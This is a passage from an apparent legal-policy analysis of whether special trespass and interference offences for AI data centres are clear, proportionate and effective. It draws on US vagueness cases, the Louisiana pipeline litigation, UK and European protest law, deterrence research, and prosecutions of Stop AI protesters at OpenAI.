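- People who cannot tell where the line is avoid lawful acts as well as unlawful ones.

Both sides accept that laws must give fair notice, as constitutional law in the United States and human rights law in Europe require. They disagree about how much uncertainty is acceptable, and judges have tolerated a good deal.

### How clear a criminal law has to be

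In the United States, a criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot understand what it forbids, or if it gives the police too little guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people wandering the streets to show police "credible and reliable" identification, because it let each officer decide what was credible.

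In *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let officers disperse people who stood around "with no apparent purpose" near a suspected gang member. The city argued that officers could arrest only those who ignored an order to move on. The Court rejected this argument because people still could not tell what would prompt the order.

Judges are more lenient towards a vague word when the setting makes its meaning clear. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), a demonstrator outside a high school challenged an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" classes. The Court upheld the ordinance because people know what a school normally does and can judge what would disrupt it.

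The doctrine also applies to laws that only raise the penalty. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury.

In Europe, a restriction on expression or assembly must be "prescribed by law". The European Court of Human Rights held in *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979) that people must be able to foresee the consequences of an act to a reasonable degree, with a lawyer's advice if necessary. Past rulings can make an old and loose phrase clear enough, and the court accepted the English concept of breach of the peace on that basis in *Steel v United Kingdom* (1998). A year later, in *Hashman and Harrup v United Kingdom*, it rejected an order that two hunt saboteurs be "of good behaviour", a standard that English law defined by what most citizens would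 think right or wrong.

An American judge can strike down a vague statute, but a British judge can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which leaves the Act in force. A British judge can, however, quash a minister's regulations.

### "Critical", "vital" and "interfere"

The least helpful definitions describe infrastructure only by its importance. Three Idaho bills of 2023, all of which failed, covered any facility "so vital to the state of Idaho" that its loss would be debilitating, according to ICNL. A Georgia bill of 2017 included anything vital to the state's "morale". The Idaho wording resembles the federal definition, which Congress wrote to guide policy. Officials can commission a study of how a data centre's loss would affect the state, but a walker at the fence has no such way to find out whether the law covers the site.

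MultiState (2025), a consultancy that tracks legislation, notes that the definition of "critical infrastructure" varies from state to state. LegiList's *SB 743* (2026) summarises Virginia's new offence as covering "other critical infrastructure, as defined in relevant law", so readers have to find that law to learn what the term covers.

Supporters reply that a trespasser knows she is trespassing, no matter how important the building is. That is a good answer if the penalty is the same at every site. But in Florida the same entry can be a misdemeanour or a five-year felony depending on how the law classifies the site, and *Johnson* suggests that she is also entitled to clear notice of that difference.

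"Interfere" is easier to defend because a court can ask what a data centre normally does and whether the defendant stopped it, as with the school in *Grayned*. Delayed deliveries remain a borderline case. The words "to any extent" in Britain's Public Order Act help to settle such cases, but only by making minor disruption count as interference.

American drafters often leave such words undefined. ICNL cites a 2025 Senate bill that would punish "disrupting" the construction of a gas pipeline with up to 20 years in prison. ICNL fears that even a lawsuit against a permit could count. A court would almost certainly reject that reading, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, including through the courts. It is less certain that a court would exclude a protester who slowed a lorry for ten minutes.

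### Louisiana's unmarked pipelines

In every criminal case, officials decide after the event whether the law covers what someone did. The vagueness objection is serious only if the law gives them no standard to apply. The fullest test of that objection so far is a six-year lawsuit over Louisiana's infrastructure trespass law.

The Louisiana law originally protected sites that people could recognise, such as refineries and power stations. In 2018 the legislature added pipelines, using a draft from the state's oil and gas association. The state has more than 125,000 miles of pipelines, many of them buried and unmarked. The change took effect on 1 August. According to *White Hat v. Landry*, a page by the protesters' lawyers at the Center for Constitutional Rights, the first charges came on 9 August, against people who had protested from kayaks on a navigable waterway.

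The three protesters at the centre of the lawsuit opposed the Bayou Bridge oil pipeline, then under construction. More than 400 people owned shares in one remote 38-acre tract on its route, and the company had reached agreements with about 350 of them. Some of the others invited the protesters onto the land, while another co-owner authorised the company to have them removed. Officers arrested two of the three over a platform that hung from a tree by a rope tied to the pipeline. They later arrested the third, and one of the first two again, over a protest at which demonstrators threw mud into machinery. The district attorney never prosecuted any of the three.

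Their complaint focused on a clause that makes it a felony to remain on the "premises" of critical infrastructure after an owner, tenant, custodian or "other authorized person" has forbidden it. Unlike two neighbouring clauses, this one applies even to places without a physical barrier around them. The statute does not define the premises of a buried pipe, so a person might be standing on them in a park or a friend's field without knowing it.

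| Date | Court | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Federal district court, Middle District | Removed the state attorney general from the case | State immunity from suit |
| May 2021 | Federal district court, Western District | Dismissed the campaign groups and landowners | They had not shown an injury that the remaining defendants caused |
| March 2024 | Federal district court, Western District | Rejected the vagueness and free-speech claims | A narrow reading of "premises", and the need for an order to leave |
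| June 2025 | Fifth Circuit court of appeals | Upheld these results, by two to one on vagueness | The same narrow reading |

In *White Hat v. Landry* (2024), Judge Robert Summerhays of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana read "premises" as land from which the owner, tenant or custodian has a right under state law to exclude people. A pipeline company has no right to clear a public park just because its pipe runs underneath, so the clause would not apply there. He also reasoned that people have notice because nobody commits this offence until someone with authority has told them to leave.

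Graves (2025) adopted this reading for the majority on appeal in *White Hat v. Murrill*. The police would have to show that the pipeline or building site was on land closed to the public and that the person had refused to leave when asked by someone with legal authority. These are questions of fact, and a law is not vague merely because some cases are close.

Judge Stephen Higginson dissented, arguing that the majority had added an exception for public places that the legislature never wrote. He also argued that an order to leave does not help a person who cannot tell whether whoever gives it has the right to do so. He wrote that the protesters were arrested for trespass on the word of the pipeline company, which state courts had found was itself trespassing on the tract when it called the police.

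Higginson has the better argument about shared land. Graves answered that property documents show who controls a tract, but a guest in a field can hardly check those documents while an officer waits. On ordinary private land with one owner, the majority is right that an order to leave removes most of the doubt.

The narrow reading is also not fully secure. A federal court's interpretation of a state law does not bind Louisiana's own judges. Graves relied on the attorney general's promise not to enforce the clause in places open to the public, but he had also held that she was the wrong person to sue, because Louisiana leaves prosecutions mainly to local district attorneys. Astha Sharma Pokharel, one of the protesters' lawyers, told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that the ruling was "an important limitation" but did not save the statute.

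The legislature has since made the narrow reading harder to apply. Louisiana Legislature's *HB1033* (2026), which the governor signed on 15 May, added "government facilities" to the list without defining the phrase. A second law, in force since August, covers "private and public roads" used primarily for oil and gas operations, and equipment travelling between sites. A judge could still hold that nobody can order people off an open public road under this statute, but would now have to explain why the legislature mentioned public roads.

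Most data centres are easier to recognise than a buried pipeline. They have walls and usually a fence, so the Louisiana ruling would probably help a state defend a trespass law that covered them. The nearest equivalent to the pipeline dispute would be on a farm crossed by a data centre's power line. If the farmer invited protesters and the utility ordered them off its strip of land, the protesters would have to guess whose permission counted.

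### Challenges to similar laws

Texas restricts drone flights over critical infrastructure and the filming of private property from the air. Press photographers argued that the First Amendment gave them a right to do both. In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (Willett, 2024), the Fifth Circuit rejected their challenge to the law as a whole. A photographer can still raise a constitutional defence if prosecutors charge her over a particular flight.

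Opponents of South Dakota's "riot boosting" laws had more success, as courts are much more willing to intervene when a law punishes speech than when it punishes being on a site. In 2019, before expected protests against the Keystone XL oil pipeline, the state passed new measures that exposed people to liability for encouraging a riot even if they took no part in it. A federal judge blocked parts of them that September because they could punish protected speech, and the state soon agreed not to enforce those parts.

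### A clear law can still cover too much

A definition can be clear and still cover too much. A statute that protects "every data centre in the state, whatever its size" would be fairly clear, but it would also protect a small building that stores nothing anyone else needs. Adding detail can help when people cannot tell what a law covers, but it may only make it more obvious that a law covers too much.

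American lawyers use "overbreadth" more narrowly, to describe a law that punishes a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate uses. All three judges in *White Hat* rejected the overbreadth claim. Graves noted that the state, like a private owner, may keep people out of working facilities that it owns. He accepted that a state could want to prevent entry as well as damage, since an intruder can cause a power cut by flipping a switch without breaking anything.

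A law on data centres could therefore survive an overbreadth challenge even if it treats a trivial site as vital. In the United States, that is mainly a problem for legislators to fix. European judges can consider it when they assess proportionality.

### Whether people stay away

The claim that unclear laws deter lawful protest is plausible but hard to prove. Schneider opposes these laws in *States challenge right to protest damage to water, land, environment*, but reports that they have led to few arrests and that there is no evidence of an effect on turnout. David Armiak of the Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group, told him that the laws were meant to create fear, which keeps people at home without any arrests.

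Low arrest numbers are consistent with Armiak's explanation, but also with a law that hardly anyone notices. The Louisiana protesters gave more direct evidence when they said they had cut back their protests for fear of prosecution, and the appeal judges accepted that this gave them the right to sue. It is less clear that vagueness caused their fear. A clear law with a five-year sentence would also frighten people, although it would let them work out where they could stand without breaking it.

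### Three ways to define a protected site

Legislators can define infrastructure by its importance, list types of facility or name individual sites on a map. The table applies each method to four places that an AI infrastructure law might cover.

| Place | Open definition: "so vital" that its loss would be debilitating | Closed list that includes "data centres" | Named site with a published map |
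|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mine | Probably outside | Arguable | Covered only if an official has named it |
| University computer cluster | Depends on the research it supports | Arguable, especially if it is one room in a teaching block | Covered up to the line on the map |
| Half-built AI training site | Probably outside, since nobody relies on it yet | Probably outside, unless the list includes construction | Covered at any stage if named |
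| AI company's office | Doubtful | Probably outside, though a large server room might count | Covered only if an official has named it |

A cryptocurrency mine is a building full of computers, so it fits a loose definition of a data centre, but it would be hard to call one vital. The Texas grid operator even pays some mines to switch off when electricity is short. A university cluster raises the opposite problem, because a few racks in a basement might produce flood forecasts that a city relies on, and a passer-by could not tell that they were there.

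A closed list is still vague if its terms are vague. A legislature defining computing facilities might borrow from Montana's 2025 law on the right to compute. As MultiState summarises it, the law covers any tools or systems, digital or analogue, that facilitate "any form of computation". In a trespass law, that definition would make a school protected infrastructure because it has calculators.

Only the map gives a definite answer for all four places. An order under section 128 of Britain's Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 uses a map in this way. A statute can also refer to an existing map, as Texas does when it defines some protected airports as those shown on a current Federal Aviation Administration chart. The map gives fair notice only if people can find it and match its line to something on the ground.

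The methods also differ in who can widen the law. Under an open definition, a prosecutor can argue that a new kind of building is vital, and nobody has to announce the change beforehand. Widening a fully closed list takes an amendment, but legislators often leave lists open by writing "includes, but is not limited to" or by letting officials add to them. ALEC's draft would let a state agency add whole classes of facility by rule, provided it published written reasons consistent with the Act's purposes. With maps, a minister can add a site quickly, but each order covers only the places it names.

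### Possible repairs

Capacity thresholds like those in Britain's cyber security bill would narrow a law by excluding small sites, and engineers can measure whether a site meets them. But they give the public little notice of which sites are covered, because nobody can see from the road whether a building uses 9 MW or 11 MW.

A published register would solve the notice problem. It could list each site's name, boundary and protection start date without describing what runs inside. Operators might object that this would give attackers a list of targets. The objection has some merit for secret sites, but large commercial data centres already appear in planning files and company announcements. Seth Pendley easily compiled addresses for his 2021 bomb plot.

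Signs are cheaper than a register and reach people who will never look at one. A useful sign would mark where the heavier offence begins and state the penalty. The statute should give signs effect only on land that the operator has a legal right to close. Otherwise, a company could extend the felony to a public footpath by putting up signs. ALEC's definition of a "restricted area" is looser, because it accepts any measure "reasonably calculated" to tell people that entry is limited.

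Legislators could also reserve the heavier offence for cases where people lost a service. Prosecutors would then have to show, for example, that a hospital lost access to its records, and simple entry would remain ordinary trespass. That would settle most arguments about whether a site was critical, but it would also make guilt depend on luck, since the same cut cable might cause a blackout at one site and nothing at another with a good backup. The ordinary law of attempt covers someone who meant to cause a blackout and failed. A site that only trains AI models would gain little from this version.

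A test based on loss of service needs a precise measure of that loss. ALEC's "substantial interruption" can mean a disruption that affects "a significant number of persons", so a jury would have to decide whether 50 people are enough. A set number of users affected and hours lost would be easier to apply. The law could instead require proof of intent, as the Illinois General Assembly's 2026 trespass bill does. Protesters know what they intend to do, even if they know nothing about the data centre's customers.

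Expiry dates can help keep lists of designated sites from growing indefinitely, but they don't make the law clearer to someone trying to understand it today. If each designation lapsed after five years, officials would have to check whether the site still existed in the same form and still mattered. If the offence itself lapsed, legislators would have to find out how often prosecutors had used it, and against whom, before voting to renew it.

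## The right to protest and the case for special offences

Signs and registers can show a protester where a data centre's land begins. What she may do on either side of the boundary depends mostly on who owns the land and whether the public normally uses it.

### Pavements, jails and shopping centres

In the United States, protesters have the strongest rights on the public pavement outside a data centre. Courts call streets, pavements and parks traditional public forums. The authorities may regulate the time, place and manner of a protest there, but the rules must be neutral about its message, closely fitted to an important public interest, and leave protesters another way to reach their audience. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics, because the state had not shown that it had seriously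 tried less restrictive measures, such as prosecuting people who blocked doors. A no-protest zone around data centres would face the same objection.

Public ownership alone does not open land to protest. In *Adderley v. Florida* (1966), about 200 students marched to the county jail in Tallahassee to protest against segregation and the arrest of fellow students. The sheriff ordered them off the grounds and arrested those who stayed. The Supreme Court upheld 32 trespass convictions by five votes to four, reasoning that a state, like a private owner, may reserve its property for the purpose it serves. The dissenters thought that a jail holding arrested protesters was an obvious place to demonstrate. The government could more easily defend closing an AI data centre on an air base to protesters, because the public has little reason to go there.

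The First Amendment restrains the government, not private landowners, so it usually gives protesters no right to stay on private land. *Lloyd Corp. v. Tanner* (1972) let a shopping centre in Portland, Oregon, exclude people handing out leaflets against the Vietnam War. In *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976), the Court held that strikers had no First Amendment right to picket their employer's shop inside a mall near Atlanta. States can give speech more protection, and California protects some leafleting in shopping centres, but those are open to the public, unlike a fenced data centre.

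### The European Convention and the choice of charge

The European Convention on Human Rights protects expression in Article 10 and peaceful assembly in Article 11. A government can restrict either right if the restriction is set out in a sufficiently clear law, pursues an aim that the Convention lists, and is proportionate.

Neither article normally gives people a right to protest on someone else's land. In *Appleby v United Kingdom* (2003), residents of Washington, in north-east England, wanted to use the privately owned shopping centre that served as their town centre to collect signatures against a plan to build on a playing field. The owner refused, and the European Court of Human Rights found no violation because the residents could still campaign elsewhere. The court left room for an exception where a ban would destroy the right altogether, as it might in a town owned entirely by one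 company. Opponents of a data centre can nearly always protest outside the gate, so the exception is unlikely to help them.

The law is less clear-cut when protesters block the road to the gate. In *DPP v Ziegler* (2021), four people lay in a road leading to a London arms fair with their arms locked together inside boxes, blocking it for about 90 minutes. The UK Supreme Court restored their acquittals, holding that even a deliberate obstruction can have a "lawful excuse" if a conviction would be disproportionate. A court should consider how long the obstruction lasted, how important the road was and whether the protest had some connection with the place.

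The High Court took a stricter view of protest on private land in *DPP v Cuciurean* (2022). A protester had occupied a tunnel on land held for the HS2 railway, and the trial judge had acquitted him, partly because the delay was tiny relative to the project. The High Court held that a judge trying aggravated trespass need not weigh proportionality in each case, because Parliament had already weighed it when defining the offence.

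The charge can therefore decide whether a court weighs the defendant's right to protest. *Written Evidence Submitted by the Network for Police Monitoring Lawyers Group*, by solicitors and barristers who represent protesters, describes a similar ruling on the interference offence in section 7 of the Public Order Act. In *R v Sarti* (2025), which arose from a Just Stop Oil protest on London roads, the Court of Appeal decided that courts need not assess proportionality separately under section 7. The lawyers point out that the same defendants could have relied on *Ziegler* if prosecutors had charged them with obstructing the highway.

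This may matter more to data-centre protesters than the length of the sentence. If 30 people sit down on an unclassified road outside a data centre today, a court trying them for obstruction has to consider how long they stayed and why they chose that spot. If ministers added data centres to section 7, prosecutors could charge the same sit-down as interference with infrastructure. The defence of reasonable excuse would remain in the Act, but human rights law would give it much less support.

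The UN Human Rights Committee is more generous to protesters. Its *General Comment No. 37* (2020) interprets the right of peaceful assembly in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which both Britain and the United States have ratified. The Committee extends the right to private land but gives due weight to the owner's interests. It considers whether the public routinely uses the space, how much the gathering would interfere with the owner, and whether people could gather elsewhere within sight and sound of their audience. It also says that disrupting traffic or daily activities is not violence, so a sit-down protest can count as a peaceful assembly. Protesters would still have a weak claim to enter a fenced site with a pavement outside, and neither British nor American judges can use the comment to set aside a statute.

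### The Crime and Policing Act 2026

Parliament changed protest law again in 2026. The Crime and Policing Act received royal assent on 29 April, and Byline Times (2026) reports that its main protest measures took effect in England and Wales on 29 June. None of them is specific to data centres, but several could affect a campaign against one:

- Senior officers must consider the "cumulative" effect of repeated protests when they decide whether to restrict a march or gathering, as Hodge Jones & Allen's *Understanding Your Protest Rights Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains. Byline Times says the duty extends to separate protests in the same area. A residents' group could therefore face restrictions partly because other people had blocked the road the week before.
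- Protesting outside the home of a public office-holder, including an MP, a peer or a candidate, is now an offence. This could affect a group that takes a planning dispute to a politician's street.
- Concealing one's identity is an offence in areas that police have designated around a protest. Liberty (2026) also lists new rules on flares and on climbing memorials.
- Ministry of Defence Police can authorise the use of certain public order and stop-and-search powers within their jurisdiction, according to the government's factsheet on police powers in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. A private data centre on defence land might fall within it.

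The government argues in its factsheet on the public order offences in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that protesters had adopted disruptive and dangerous tactics and that the law had gaps. Some of these gaps were narrow. When an earlier government proposed the rule on face coverings in 2024, police could already order people at designated protests to remove them. According to the College of Policing's *Face coverings and pyrotechnics at protests*, the new offence would let officers arrest anyone who ignored the order. Human Rights Watch's *New UK Law Includes Stifling New Protest Measures* (2026) questions the need for the rules on cumulative disruption and places of worship. Two opposing marches in London on 16 May, before the rules were in force, drew tens of thousands of people and were largely peaceful. This is some evidence against the measures, but it has little bearing on a small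 group that returns to the same data centre gate every week.

Section 11 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a less noticed provision, is more relevant to data centres. It creates an offence of trespassing with intent to commit a crime. The offence would cover an intruder who enters a server building planning to cut cables, and the prosecutor would not have to show that the building was critical to anyone.

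### How much harm a blockade can do

The case for special offences for data centres depends on four claims: that disruption causes unusually large harm, that ordinary law deters too few people, that heavier penalties would deter more, and that exemptions would protect lawful protesters.

The best evidence for the first claim comes from accidents. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down more than 600 public computer systems and destroyed civil servants' files that had no backup. An arsonist could in principle cause the same damage. But the damage was so severe because the government had kept so much in one place, and longer sentences for trespass would not change that.

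Nobody at a data-centre protest has caused anything comparable, but delays at a building site can still cost a developer a great deal. Schneider's article on pipeline protests cites a First Peoples Worldwide estimate that Energy Transfer Partners, the company behind the Dakota Access pipeline, lost $8.2 billion through delays. The estimate covers both social unrest and legal filings, so it includes losses caused by people exercising their right to go to court. If legislators count a company's losses as harm to critical infrastructure, a delay at a training site could be ranked as more serious than a hospital's loss of records.

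### Whether ordinary law deters too few people

The best evidence for special offences is that activists have returned to the same sites even though ordinary criminal law applied. Stop AI, a small group based in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants a permanent ban on the development of advanced AI, says it blocked entrances or roads at OpenAI's offices on three days in September and October 2024. Members returned in February 2025, when charges were already pending. Activists also went to the Microsoft site in Amsterdam in July 2026 and again that November.

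English police complain that they usually cannot arrest someone for trespass alone. In *Getting the balance right?* (2021), the police inspectorate for England and Wales gave cautious support to new powers. It found that forces too often leaned towards protesters and recommended a "modest reset". But it opposed one of the tougher ideas it considered, orders banning named people from protests, and doubted that they would be an effective deterrent.

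The objection to special offences is that ordinary law is already severe, particularly in England. Public nuisance carries up to ten years in prison, ten times the maximum under section 7. According to the NetPol Lawyers Group, the Court of Appeal held in *R v AFY* (2025) that blocking access to private premises can be a public nuisance even if the wider public suffers no disruption. The prosecutor need not prove that anyone tried to get in and failed. This ruling is harder to apply to a data centre than to a shop, because the public has no general permission to drive up to a server hall. But the offence also covers serious inconvenience to "a section of the public", which might include the data centre's users.

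American prosecutors have also relied on ordinary offences, even after major disruption. American Community Media's *‘Moral Conviction is Not Criminal Intent’* reports that in July 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted seven people of misdemeanours for blocking the Golden Gate Bridge for four hours in a protest about Gaza, but could not agree on a felony conspiracy charge. *Golden Gate Bridge protesters receive their sentence* (Kafton, 2026) reports that a judge gave the seven jail time and fines in August.

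Prosecutors have rarely used the American infrastructure laws, so supporters have too few cases to show that these laws stopped people whom ordinary trespass law had failed to stop.

### Whether longer sentences deter more

Daniel Nagin's review of research on other crimes, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), concluded that the chance of arrest deters people much more reliably than the length of the sentence. On that evidence, an operator would get more deterrence from cameras and a quick police response than from a felony statute.

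Harsher sentences can still deter to some extent. Helland and Tabarrok (2007) estimated that the threat of 25 years to life for a third conviction cut felony arrests by 17 to 20 per cent among Californians with two serious convictions. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009) studied prisoners whom Italy released early on condition that they would serve the rest of their sentence if they reoffended. Each extra month remaining on the sentence reduced the probability of reoffending by about 1.3 per cent. Neither group closely resembles protesters who want to be arrested.

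The closest British example is Just Stop Oil. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five of its activists to four or five years for planning to block the M25, London's orbital motorway. The Court of Appeal shortened the terms in March 2025, and later that month the group said it would end its campaign of direct action. It claimed victory because the government had adopted its demand to stop licensing new oil and gas. The sentences probably contributed to the decision, if only by removing experienced organisers. But the charge was conspiracy to cause a public nuisance, so if the sentences helped end the campaign, they are evidence that ordinary English law can deter protesters.

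Harsh treatment may also provoke people. Christian Davenport's review *State Repression and Political Order* (2007) found that repression sometimes reduces dissent, sometimes increases it and sometimes has no clear effect. Much of that research concerns governments far more brutal than those discussed here, so it cannot predict what a five-year maximum would do in Florida. A more practical worry is that if climbing the fence already brings a felony charge, an intruder has less reason to leave the equipment alone.

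### What an exemption protects, and when

A protester who reaches trial has some legal protection. Several infrastructure statutes exempt lawful assembly, and Britain's section 7 has a defence for trade disputes. Courts can also read a law narrowly, as the federal judges did with Louisiana's trespass offence.

Many protesters need protection before their case reaches court. An officer at the gate decides whether to arrest them, usually without hearing legal argument. A protester who is later acquitted has still lost the chance to protest and may have spent a night in a cell. The NetPol Lawyers Group, made up of defence lawyers arguing for reform, finds it difficult to think of any protest activity in Britain that carries no risk of arrest, although thousands of people march every month without trouble. The risk is greater for someone on the boundary of a site, such as a picket standing partly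 on a company's drive.

A drafter can reduce the problem by putting the exemption into the definition of the offence. Police then have to consider the exemption before they arrest, and the prosecutor has to disprove it, which is not the case for the defences in section 7.

### Stop AI at OpenAI's doors

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down. According to the prosecution's account in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business after Chaining Doors*, OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue protesting on the pavement a few feet away. The protesters refused to move, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

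Three people faced trial over Stop AI's blockades. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that a judge issued a warrant for Sam Kirchner in November 2025 after he missed a hearing. Police arrested Guido Reichstadter again that December for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, became the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. She faced up to a year in jail, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

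The defendants admitted the blockade and argued necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In California a defendant must show, among other things, that there was an emergency, that she had no adequate legal alternative and that a reasonable person would have thought the act necessary. Kaufmyn believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. Her lawyer subpoenaed OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, but a judge cancelled the subpoena. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her.

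The jury convicted her on all four counts: trespass with intent to interfere with a business, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports her, says in NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* that the jury rejected the necessity defence. Even a juror who shared her fears might have rejected it. The protest was on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, so the chain could hardly have delayed any research, and she could have protested lawfully on the pavement a few steps away.

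Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the protester was sentenced to 14 days, of which she would serve seven, starting on 14 August 2026. The judge also ordered her to stay 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. According to her lawyer, the judge dismissed the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". He may have relied on the statute's exemption for people engaged in constitutionally protected activity. If so, the exemption led to the dismissal of that count, but only after a jury had convicted her, and the other three counts stood.

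She would probably have fared worse in England. According to the media law blog Inforrm (2024), a series of Court of Appeal decisions has removed the defences of necessity and lawful excuse from protest cases, so an English judge might not have let the jury consider her reasons.

The case gives little support for special offences. Existing law gave the police grounds to act on the day and led to a short jail term. It also gave prosecutors an offence, trespass with intent to interfere with a business, that distinguishes someone like Kaufmyn from a person who wanders onto the forecourt. The case also shows how hard this kind of defendant is to deter. Kaufmyn said before the trial that she was not worried about jail, and after it that she would keep organising. She and her colleagues were, however, already moving their demonstrations from AI companies to City Hall. A heavier penalty might have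 hastened that move, but it would also have made the trial more dramatic, and the group wanted a trial partly for the publicity.

### An arrest at a county meeting

A company wants to build a 950,000-square-foot data centre beside a residential area in Imperial County, California, which has no large data centre yet. On 7 April 2026 the county's Board of Supervisors met to vote on combining the plots of land for the project. One resident held up signatures for a petition to remove the board's chair from office and told her, "Count your days." Ismael Arvizu, who had spoken against the project earlier in the meeting, cheered and clapped. He says an officer then made him leave without explanation, and police arrested him outside the chamber.

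Arvizu told the Los Angeles Times that the charges were trespassing, disturbing the peace, resisting arrest and threatening a public official, but KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026) lists only disorderly conduct and resisting arrest. The sheriff's office sent the case to the district attorney for review, and it is not clear what he decided.

If Arvizu did no more than cheer, the case against him is weak. In *In re Kay* (1970), the California Supreme Court held that the crime of disturbing a meeting requires substantial interference with it, and that some heckling and clapping is a normal part of political events. A charge of resisting arrest would not solve this problem, because the prosecutor has to prove that the officer was acting lawfully.

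The officials had some reason to be nervous. The shooting at the Indianapolis councillor's home had happened only days earlier, and the board's chair later wrote about a post saying that she and a colleague were "not going to survive this". On 17 April deputies arrested a 22-year-old man for allegedly threatening a data-centre developer on Facebook. The district attorney expected to charge him with online harassment and with making criminal threats, which is a felony under general law. If he made the threats, the law already treats them as serious, whatever the target's business.

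No infrastructure offence would have applied to Arvizu, and none would have made anyone safer that day. The Los Angeles Times mentions similar arrests elsewhere. Police arrested an Oklahoma farmer for trespassing after he spoke slightly longer than his three minutes, and three women in Wisconsin after they refused to leave a meeting and chanted "recall" at council members. These cases weaken the claim that the police need more offences, because they show that officers can already use ordinary ones too readily against people who have come to take part in local government. *‘I don't trust them’* (Meyers, 2026) reports that the Imperial dispute has since moved into local elections.

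### Penalties for the site or for the harm

Most special offences attach a heavier penalty to the kind of site. A legislature could attach it to the harm instead, wherever the act happened. The two rules would often treat the same person very differently:

| Act | Heavier penalty under a site rule? | Heavier penalty under a harm rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding up a banner for an hour inside a working data centre | Yes | No |
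| Chaining an AI company's office doors on a Saturday | No, unless the list includes offices | No, unless the chain trapped or injured someone |
| Cutting a fibre cable in a field and taking a hospital's records offline | Only if the list includes cables | Yes |
| Occupying a crane at an unfinished data centre | Only if the law covers construction | Only if the developer's delay counts |
| Cheering at a county meeting | No | No |

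The site rule is easier for police to apply, because an officer can see that someone is inside a fence but may not know for hours whether a hospital has lost its records. A legislature might also reasonably want to keep strangers away from high-voltage equipment and cooling valves before anything goes wrong. These arguments support a power to arrest and remove intruders, but they do not clearly justify five years in prison for someone who touched nothing.

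Under a rule based on harm, legislators have to decide whose losses count. If an operator's lost revenue counts, a peaceful blockade of a very expensive site could bring a heavier sentence than an attack on a small data centre that supports an ambulance service. If only disruption to public services counts, the rule would give little protection to a site that trains models for its owner.

Companies that own large training sites would therefore prefer the site rule. Hospitals and banks that rent space in small data centres would do better under the harm rule, because it would cover their data in any building and on any cable.
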